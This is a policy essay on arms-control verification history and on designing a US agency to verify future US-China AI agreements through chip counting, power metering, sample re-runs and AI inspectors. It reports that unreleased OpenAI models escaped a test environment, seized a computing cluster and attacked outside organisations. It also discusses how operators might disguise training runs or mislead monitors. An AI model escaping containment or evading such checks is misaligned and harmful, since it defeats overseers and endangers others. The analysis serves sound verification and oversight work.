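The 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons was not yet in force in the early 1980s, though both governments said they would observe it. American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic stations. They had learned how to do this mostly from explosions in Nevada, whose size they knew. A simplified version of the relationship is:

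magnitude = A + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of A depends on the rock below the test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs part of the seismic wave, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a stronger signal from Semipalatinsk than from Nevada.

Suppose A is 4.45 at Semipalatinsk and 4.10 in Nevada, a difference close to what many seismologists found. A Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada value would calculate a yield of about 440 kilotons and report a gross violation. More tests would make the result look more precise without revealing the mistake, because the same error affects every estimate.

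By the 1980s government analysts were correcting for part of this difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. President Reagan's compliance reports still called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation". Civilian leaders at the Pentagon and the Defense Intelligence Agency defended the higher estimates, but university seismologists disagreed. Livermore, which opposed a complete test ban, thought the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. In 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which reduced its estimates by about a fifth.

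The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the treaty. The joint experiment that year also let American analysts measure a Soviet explosion on site. The accusation about large tests faded, and the State Department's concern about this treaty today is whether Russia failed to give notice of very small ones.

In this case the corrections came from several sources because many people had the data. Any university could use Vela's recordings, so a professor could repeat the government's calculation. The yellow rain samples were few and mostly held by government, and that argument took much longer to settle.

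### Should the negotiator certify the deal?

Holum sees an inherent conflict between wanting to close a deal and insisting that it be verifiable, and he complained in 2013 that the same assistant secretary was often responsible for both. Near the end of long talks, a negotiator may need to make one more concession to get a deal, and giving up an inspection right may be the easiest. If the same official then has to tell Congress whether the agreement can be verified, an honest answer might mean admitting that the concession was a mistake. The conflict continues after the treaty takes effect, because a finding that the treaty was violated also reflects on the person who negotiated it.

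Congress has tried to limit this optimism by law. When the State Department assesses how far a proposal can be verified, the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires it to assume that the other side will use every method of concealment the agreement doesn't expressly ban and will change its normal practices to make verification harder. But the department still applies this standard to proposals it negotiates itself.

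The usual reply is that a separate verification office can become a lobby against agreements. People will blame it for missing a violation, but rarely for a useful treaty that never got signed. An office that assumes maximum concealment can also find a way for a party to cheat on almost any agreement. A 2004 State Department web page, *Bureau of Verification and Compliance*, described the bureau's job as preparing "rigorous noncompliance assessments", which suggests that its staff expected to find violations.

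This worry has some basis in history. ACDA's separate verification bureau dated from the early 1980s, when the agency's leaders were often hostile to arms control. In 1984 the administration forwarded to Congress, without endorsing it, an arms control advisory committee's list of 17 Soviet violations over 25 years. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for offering little evidence against other countries while the administration was abandoning American commitments.

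The record does not fully support either side. The 2020 report came from an administration that disliked most arms control treaties, yet it found Russia in compliance with New START. Ford, who was then arguing for tougher agreements, described strategic arms as a "success story". An office that only wanted to discredit treaties would probably not have reported that Russia was complying.

The INF case also counts somewhat against Holum's argument. The Obama administration had combined arms control and verification in one bureau and wanted more agreements with Moscow, but in 2014 it still found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. The finding came slowly, however. Flight tests had begun in 2008, the United States first raised the missile with Russia in 2013, and the compliance reports from 2010 to 2013 recorded no issues under the treaty. Analysts need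 time to work out the range of a new missile, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone held back evidence. But during those years the administration was also winning ratification of New START and putting it into effect, and a finding by officials with less at stake would have been easier to trust.

Congress responded in 2017 by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to notify it within 15 days of concluding that a new Russian system was inconsistent with the INF Treaty. The State Department could therefore no longer decide when Congress learned of such a system, though it could still decide what to say to Moscow.

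On balance, a separate office seems worth having if its authority is narrow. It should say what the evidence shows and whether a party has broken the agreement, and leave other officials to recommend sanctions or withdrawal. That would give the office less opportunity to campaign for leaving a treaty.

### Russia in 2023

When the Senate approved New START, it required a yearly report on whether the President could certify Russian compliance (State Department, 2025). In January 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying because it had refused to allow inspections on its territory or to meet in the treaty's joint commission. Faulkner reported in *US accuses Russia of non-compliance with major nuclear arms control treaty* that the department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit.

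This is one of the better examples of a careful finding, because the department kept the violation separate from what it was less sure about. The United States knew for certain that Russia had turned away American inspectors, and the treaty clearly gave them the right to inspect. It knew much less about the number of warheads on Russian missiles, partly because there had been no inspections.

The US response was also limited. According to the State Department, the United States stopped sending treaty data and most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld missile test data. The department called these steps proportionate and reversible, and the United States continued to observe the treaty's limits on weapons. Russia did not return to compliance, so a sound finding and a measured response were not enough to restore the inspections.

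### China in 2026

The American accusation against China is harder to assess. In February 2026 DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to muffle it. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban. China denied it and said the United States wanted a pretext for testing again. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China.

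The public evidence is a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 from the region of China's test site at Lop Nur. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary for arms control and nonproliferation, as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The test-ban organisation detected two tiny events twelve seconds apart but could not identify their cause with confidence, because its network is designed for explosions of about 500 tons or more. NORSAR in Norway thought the signal could be consistent with an explosion, but said that an earthquake can look similar when the best data come from a single station. It could not confirm or refute the American claim.

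The published findings on Chinese testing have also changed from one administration to the next. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments in 2018. A later report, under President Biden, kept the concern about Lop Nur but left out some of the earlier allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The April 2025 edition listed no new issues about test moratoria in its unclassified text. Two months before the next report was due, an under secretary stated as fact in a speech that China had conducted a test. Intelligence agencies may well have had new information or a better analysis of the old signal, but an outside reader cannot tell whether the evidence or the policy changed.

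Yeaw also led the American delegation that met Russian and Chinese officials in Geneva later that month, WTOP reported. He therefore both presented the evidence for a violation and negotiated with the country he had accused, an arrangement very close to the one Holum warned about. The risk here may be the opposite, that a negotiator is too ready to allege a violation, because an accusation can be useful pressure in a negotiation. By October 2026 the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits would help settle the dispute only if they included Lop Nur and allowed suitable measurements there.

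### Making a finding easier to trust

A government can publish more of its reasoning than it usually does. It often has to hide how it obtained evidence, but it can name the treaty clause, describe the type of evidence and list the innocent explanations it has ruled out. Publishing these details would have exposed the weakness of the yellow rain case early.

Dissent is harder to publish because the State Department needs the intelligence director's agreement. The public report therefore gives a single position, and may omit a disagreement like the one between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency over Soviet tests. Agencies have long been able to record their disagreement in notes to American intelligence estimates, and could do the same in compliance reports, at least in the classified annexes. Another government might quote a published dissent in its own defence, but a unanimous finding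 that is later discredited does more harm.

Outside review works best before the government makes an accusation. A standing panel of scientists with security clearances could see the raw data, and the government could send parts of each sample to several laboratories without telling them which samples were controls. Both steps take time, and a president facing an urgent threat may not wait. But most disputed cases have lasted for years, and another month of checking would have done no harm in any of the three cases from the 1980s.

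## What an AI agreement would ask of such an agency

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives a government the right to inspect another country's AI data centres, so an agency for verifying AI agreements would have no foreign sites to visit and no violations to judge. It could still do research and support negotiators, because the United States and China have started talking about the subject.

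### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the main result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) notes that the official dialogue lapsed for more than two years. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart it.

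Shortly before the US and Chinese leaders' next summit, in Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that might affect national security (TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026)). The leaders signed no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). But on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). Bessent later said he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).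 In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The newest understanding dates from 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of checking compliance, and it is hard to think of one, since neither army would let the other watch its commanders at work. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

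Future agreements could demand much more than this. The table compares three possibilities, starting with the least demanding.

| Agreement | What someone has to observe | Where | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying incidents | That an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly did | Company networks, military commands, the computers of victims | The company or armed force concerned, then its own government |
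| Agreed safety tests | That a model took the test, how it did, and whether the same model is now in use | Test laboratories and the data centres that run the model | Government testing bodies, perhaps with foreign observers |
| Limits on large training runs | How many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are computing | Chip factories and data centres, including those in third countries | Intelligence agencies, inspectors and installed devices |

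### Notifying incidents

A government can only pass on warnings that it receives. In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Without such a law, American warnings depend on companies choosing to report their own incidents.

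Company reports would also miss accidents inside the armed forces. According to a TechSpot article based on anonymous sources, the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. Because of a chatbot's mistake, an intelligence report had falsely suggested that the ship carried materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. China would presumably want to hear about such an incident, and the United States would be reluctant to describe it. American and Chinese security experts have called for a separate military hotline, but by late September neither government had endorsed the idea.

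Neither side could do much to verify that the other was reporting everything. Investigators might trace a Chinese model's attack on American computers, but if a Chinese laboratory stopped an escape in time, nobody abroad would know about it. The agency would therefore need a duty office to handle notifications more than it would need inspectors. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center did similar work when it carried treaty messages to Moscow, though an AI office would also need staff who could judge within hours whether a company's report described a real danger. The two governments would have to agree in advance how much detail an alert should include, because too much could reveal the software flaw that the model had exploited.

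### Agreed safety tests

An exchange of testing practices needs no verification, since neither side promises to act on what it learns. A firmer agreement might require leading models to pass specified tests before release, for example on whether they can plan a cyberattack. The United States already has some power to act on test results at home. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after officials found capabilities like those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models.

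The other side would want to know that the test was fair and that the model in use was the one tested. The second point is easier to check. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers in a very large file. Testers can calculate a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single number and reveals practically nothing about the weights. An inspector can later compare this hash with that of the file in a data centre. But the operator's computer might report the hash of one file while running another.

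Some Chinese scholars are also interested in solving this problem. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, combined with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the weights or data. Such proofs exist in principle, but they require so much extra computing that IFP lists faster ones as a goal for a prize competition.

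An agreement that required tests only before release would also miss models still in development or internal use, such as the OpenAI models that escaped in July, which were still unreleased. Companies increasingly use their best models internally to help develop the next ones, so the agreement would miss some of the most capable systems.

### Limits on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most demanding kind of agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI systems. The researchers consider verification essential because the parties would not trust each other.

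The size of a training run is the total number of calculations in it:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a treaty caps a training run at 10²⁶ operations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 29 days, one with 10,000 chips in about 290 days, and one with 300 chips in more than 25 years. To catch a forbidden run before it finished, verifiers would have to find a hidden site of 10,000 chips within about nine months, but they could ignore one with 300.

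The parties would have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient, and the verifiers would have to find smaller and smaller sites. IFP says training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient every year. If so, after one year a developer could produce the same model with 10²⁵ operations, and the site with 10,000 chips would finish it in 29 days.

### Finding the chips

Counting chips is the part that most resembles traditional arms control. Few companies make the most advanced ones, so sales records are a good place to start. IFP wants the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also processes chemical declarations, to keep a registry of AI chips. Intelligence agencies can use satellites and infrared sensors to look for large data centres, which give off a lot of heat.

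These sources have gaps that will probably grow. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy, because it wants to build up its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind, but the chips it makes will not appear in American sales records. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a stronger reason to make chips that outsiders cannot count. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, so finding a chip does not reveal who is using it. New American rules in November restricted such rentals.

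### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors could visit a declared data centre today, count the chips and compare the total with the declaration. The host could use managed access, as chemical companies do, to cover anything irrelevant to the inspection. But inspectors couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement reached now would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down, and warns that "pacing" AI development could then become a euphemism for pausing it.

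Researchers are therefore trying to check the computation itself while keeping the model and data secret. The table gives the state of each method, based mainly on IFP's assessment.

| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellites and heat sensors | Roughly how many chips exist and where the large sites are | Usable now, with gaps |
| Inspection visits | How many chips a declared site has | Usable now, if an agreement allowed it |
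| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects and false records | Usable now where staff are safe to speak |
| Power meters | Whether a site is probably training models or running them | Research |
| Re-running samples of the work | Whether the operator described its jobs truthfully | Small pilots |
| Secure reporting built into chips | What code a chip is running | Limited versions on sale |
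| AI inspectors | Whether confidential records reveal a violation | Research |

The power method tells training apart from serving users by the pattern of electricity use. Thousands of chips training one model work in step, so their electricity use is high and has large coordinated peaks. Chips that serve many users tend to draw less power, more evenly. A meter can record this difference without revealing anything about the model, but IFP considers it an open question whether an operator could disguise one kind of work as the other. Training has also become harder to recognise because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem and learns from the successful ones, and producing those answers is the same kind of computation as serving users.

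Re-running samples works more like a tax audit. The operator first declares every job and commits to a fingerprint of its inputs and results. Taps on the network cables record fingerprints of the traffic, so that the operator can't change its declaration later. The verifier then picks a few jobs at random, and a sealed computer that both sides have examined runs them again. The computer reports only whether the results match within a small tolerance, which is needed because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

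The verifier can check a small sample of the declared jobs. If a fraction f of the jobs is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the jobs are false, 300 checks would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. But the formula applies only to jobs that pass through the taps, not to jobs run in a second data centre that the operator has not declared, so the verifier still has to count chips.

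The pilots are modest so far. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British engineering firm Amodo, describes two. Amodo is building a system for re-running samples on one rack of chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a set of servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Lucid's project is probably the closest AI verification has come to the 1967 warhead test, in which the organisers planted fakes and counted how many the inspectors caught.

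Inspectors could also use the signed statements that some advanced chips can already produce about the code they are running, but they would have to trust the chip's maker. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a chip designed in California, and an American inspector would feel the same about a Chinese one. Taps and meters avoid part of this problem because the two sides can design them together.

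An AI inspector would be an AI system that both sides trust. It would read an operator's confidential records, answer a narrow question such as whether the agreement was broken, and then have its memory erased. The idea resembles the information barrier that Britain and Norway built for inspecting warheads. Unlike that barrier, which measures radiation, an AI inspector would read text that the operator may have written to mislead it. IFP expects a constant contest between such inspectors and the people trying to fool them.

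Inspectors can use human sources without any new technology, and an engineer may know about an undeclared project that no sensor would find. The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism and says that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. But human sources are only useful if staff are free to speak, and a US bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending when IFP wrote its report. Interviews may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

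Experts differ on how far off a working system is. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that many agreements looked verifiable without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It estimated that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing. The two views are compatible, because the Oxford estimate depends on an effort that had hardly begun by late 2026.

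### How AI differs from warheads and chemicals

Private companies own nearly everything an AI agreement would cover, and they also owned most of the plants covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI is easier in that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas the convention affects hundreds of American firms. But a single data centre may involve a landlord, a cloud company and several customers who keep secrets from one another, and each of them might want a say in what inspectors see.

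Software is also easy to copy. When American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy a missile, there was one fewer missile, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy on a disk in a safe. Researchers are working on ways to prove that a particular machine has wiped its memory, though this can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. A limit on existing models would therefore be nearly impossible to verify, which is one reason most proposals concentrate on chips and new training runs.

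AI also changes much faster than the subjects of earlier treaties. The Geneva seismologists spent nearly 20 years preparing a monitoring network, while the physics of earthquakes stayed the same. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, so a capability that one government wants to restrict may soon exist in the other country. A treaty would need technical rules that the parties could change without renegotiating the whole text.

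The hardest difference from nuclear inspection is in protecting secrets. A foreign inspector who learned how a warhead was built would still need plutonium or enriched uranium to make one, but a model's weights are the finished product, and a thief with enough chips could start using them the same day. AI companies cannot yet reliably protect their weights from a well-resourced government, according to IFP, and any tap or sealed computer that a foreign government helped to design could be used to steal them. Inspectors in the 1967 warhead test saw classified items at every level of access. An AI company might reasonably refuse an inspection that risked exposing its weights, even if nothing else was at risk.

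AI also has some advantages for verification. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs as much electricity as a town, so it is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building. Data centres also already record most of their activity, and verifiers could check those records.

### What governments could do today

Governments have more people who can test AI models than who can verify agreements about them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, both test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. According to tomsmilton, AISI is so well regarded that it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. These institutes could do most of the technical work for an agreement on safety tests. For a limit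 on training, they would also need specialists in data-centre hardware and in defending it against a hostile government. tomsmilton wants AISI to set up a verification team with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

China has no clear counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists nine agencies and networks with a stake in AI safety, including ministries, the security services and the army, and says that none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. It predicts that one to two years of work will produce a loose set of arrangements, such as exchanges between expert bodies under political supervision, rather than a single arms control treaty.

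The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats covers malicious uses of AI, but it mostly does diplomacy. The Treasury Secretary has given much of the public explanation of the talks with China. No American office has the main job of telling him or anyone else whether a proposed limit could be checked.

Very few people work on AI verification. In August 2026 tomsmilton estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that the field had spent less than £15 million in total. He runs Amodo, which would benefit from government funding, and he admits to "talking our own book". IFP puts the number at barely 50 people, even by some optimistic measures, though its figure may include researchers and policy specialists as well as engineers. The two estimates are not fully independent, because IFP thanks him for comments on its report. Even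 50 people would be a quarter of the number of inspectors that the On-Site Inspection Agency had identified before its first inspection.

### The employees' letter and the proposals that followed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They worried that companies would soon automate AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They thought each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the tools that governments and companies would need to "deliberately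 pace the frontier".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter was also vague about what pacing would involve, and it went to a government whose president, according to TechSpot, has called AI safety concerns a "hoax".

IFP answered with 23 proposals and a more precise definition. Governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses for existing models. This is less drastic than a cap on training, but it may be harder to verify. A check that a data centre does no training would miss an AI system that writes research code, because writing code involves running a model rather than training one. A verifier would need to know what the system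 was working on, which a company wants to hide. It might be more practical to check that only approved models do such work, which Amodo gives as a possible target.

The proposals most relevant to verification are these:

- Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184.
- CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to fund research, decide what needs verifying and advise negotiators.
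- The consortium would arrange shared hardware for experiments, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.
- It would also coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre to find out whether the devices work together at a reasonable cost.
- The Pentagon's research agency, which ran Vela in the 1960s, would start a programme to build prototypes.
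- Intelligence agencies would track where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for.

Other proposals on the list would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead and the leverage it brings. A Chinese negotiator might see these as evidence that verification is another way to hold China back. IFP answers that the United States and the Soviet Union verified agreements while competing in everything else. That is true, but the United States was not asking the Soviet Union to stay permanently behind in missiles.

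IFP also suggests a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and makes mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would improve on the 1967 test because teams with money at stake would probably invent better tricks than the organisers could. It would also produce the error rates that negotiators need. But if only American and allied teams took part, Chinese officials would have no more reason to believe the results than Soviet officials had to believe American calculations about underground explosions.

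IFP recommends that the two governments discuss in their dialogue which technologies they would accept. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese, American and British researchers, discuss how to develop methods that both countries trust. Joint experiments could begin before either government accepts any limit, as Britain and Norway spent years on warhead verification without a treaty to verify. When Bessent described the dialogue in November, he mentioned alerts, testing practices and keeping humans in control, but not joint work on verification.

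## Choosing a design for an AI verification and research body

The United States and China could talk about AI for years before either accepts a limit that needs verifying. A government therefore has to decide both whether to build a verification body now, for an agreement that may never exist, and what form it should take.

### Building before there is an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States should not want such an agreement. They argue that American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They add that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in chips and leading models. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with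 "no inspectable change in inventory". They would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and trained people. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

The fact that a model has many uses is a good argument against an agreement on how people may use AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, because training takes large numbers of chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time cannot be inspected either, but they do not discuss the power meters, network taps and sample re-runs that researchers are now testing. Their distrust of China is a reason to demand good verification before signing anything, and a government can find out whether good verification is possible only if someone tries to build it.

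Even a government that agrees with Dodge and Hochberg would need some of the same research. They describe serious gaps in current export controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. A policy of denial and a treaty both depend on knowing where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger against joint research. They note that the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s spread technology and training that some countries later used for weapons. Work with Chinese engineers on secure chips could also teach them things the United States would rather keep secret.

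An agency built to verify treaties may lobby for them, as Tierney thought ACDA did. ACDA's record only partly supports him, because under Reagan its leaders often opposed agreements. The risk may be greater for AI, because so few people work on verifying AI agreements that the same people are likely to propose the devices, build them and advise the government on whether they work. For example, tomsmilton wants Britain to fund this research and also runs a company that does it. A government can reduce the risk by paying a separate team to defeat the devices and by publishing that team's successes.

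The main reply to the sceptics is that the most useful research bodies came before the treaties they served. Vela started four years before the 1963 test ban, and ACDA seven years before the NPT. Finnish chemists and the Geneva seismologists each began about twenty years before the treaties that used their work. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency only a month after signing the INF Treaty, and it was ready in time. So research seems to need years of notice, while a government can set up an inspectorate in months if it already employs the right people. These examples are biased towards success, since they leave out work such as Canada's PAXSAT satellite designs, which nobody ever used. But a wrong guess at this stage would be cheap. tomsmilton thinks a project costing £10 million, roughly a third of what the OPCW plans to spend on verification in 2026, would put Britain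 in the lead.

Waiting also makes the work harder, because verifiers have to find smaller sites as training becomes more efficient. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a slower trend than the one IFP cites. At that rate, about 370 chips could do three years from now what takes 10,000 today. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They also expect it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to report accurately on a state that is secretly cheating.

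This trend is also a reason not to build too much at once. Much of the training inspectors received on the data centres of 2026 might be out of date by the time a treaty took effect. A small research team can change direction more easily than an inspectorate.

### A team inside an AI institute

tomsmilton wants the British government to start with such a team, inside its AI Security Institute. The institute would begin by reviewing other groups' verification projects and perhaps trying to beat them, for example by disguising a training run as ordinary use of a model. It could do this without funding any outside groups. The institute would also ask AI companies which projects they most want, make early grants to researchers, and then hire a team of its own. The team would host joint experiments and act as Britain's contact for international talks. He wants ambitious international experiments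 in 2027 and a place for verification on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva.

The plan covers research and support for negotiators and leaves the other four jobs for later. It gives the institute no new power over companies, so the team would rely on their goodwill. The institute has already recruited people from American AI developers for what tomsmilton calls a "tour of duty", which eases the pay problem somewhat. But short tours would not produce people like the ACDA specialists who worked on one issue for 15 years or more, so the team would also need some permanent senior posts.

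The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, the American institute. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Part of the money would pay for a computing facility secure enough to withstand a foreign intelligence service. By law, the centre's head would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, able to put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. These rights would formally give the head better access than the 1999 merger gave the Under Secretary for Arms Control. But the centre would still belong to a standards institute inside the Commerce Department, and the 1999 safeguards show how easily such rights fall out of use when a department's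 leaders do not want them.

The proposal gives the centre no role in verifying treaties, though it mentions that other researchers have suggested a cluster of 128 to 512 chips for verifying and evaluating AI development, and its policy staff would include international liaisons. The centre would mainly test models, respond to emergencies and research how to make AI reliable. A verification team there could easily be neglected, because testers have urgent work whenever a company finishes a new model, while research for a future treaty can always be postponed. A separate budget line for verification would help.

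Congress has been considering something smaller. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress had given it up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. A cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire might matter more to a verification team than the budget, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that cap.

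Obernolte's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, so a hostile Senate committee could not keep the post empty as Helms did with ACDA's. But the official would depend heavily on the Secretary.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess whether the largest AI developers adequately control catastrophic risks. The organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would not check whether other countries comply with a treaty, but after a few years they would employ people who know how AI companies work internally, whom a government could recruit as inspectors.

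Several other proposals would place an AI office in the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have put a review office there. A broader draft law described by the Office of Rep. Trahan would formally establish CAISI in the department. Commerce already controls chip exports and collects chemical companies' declarations, so it would be a natural place for a national authority on AI. But during chemical inspections, its officials sometimes protected companies more stubbornly than the companies wanted.

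### A new department, a bureau or a laboratory

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

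*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes a Cabinet-level department with more power over companies than any other American proposal discussed here would give a government body. Its rank would give it regular access to the President. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and American policy would be to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The proposal is much weaker on verifying agreements, because it includes no method for checking another country.

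Their definition of superintelligence would be hard for inspectors to apply. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. To apply it abroad, inspectors would have to test foreign models, which is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

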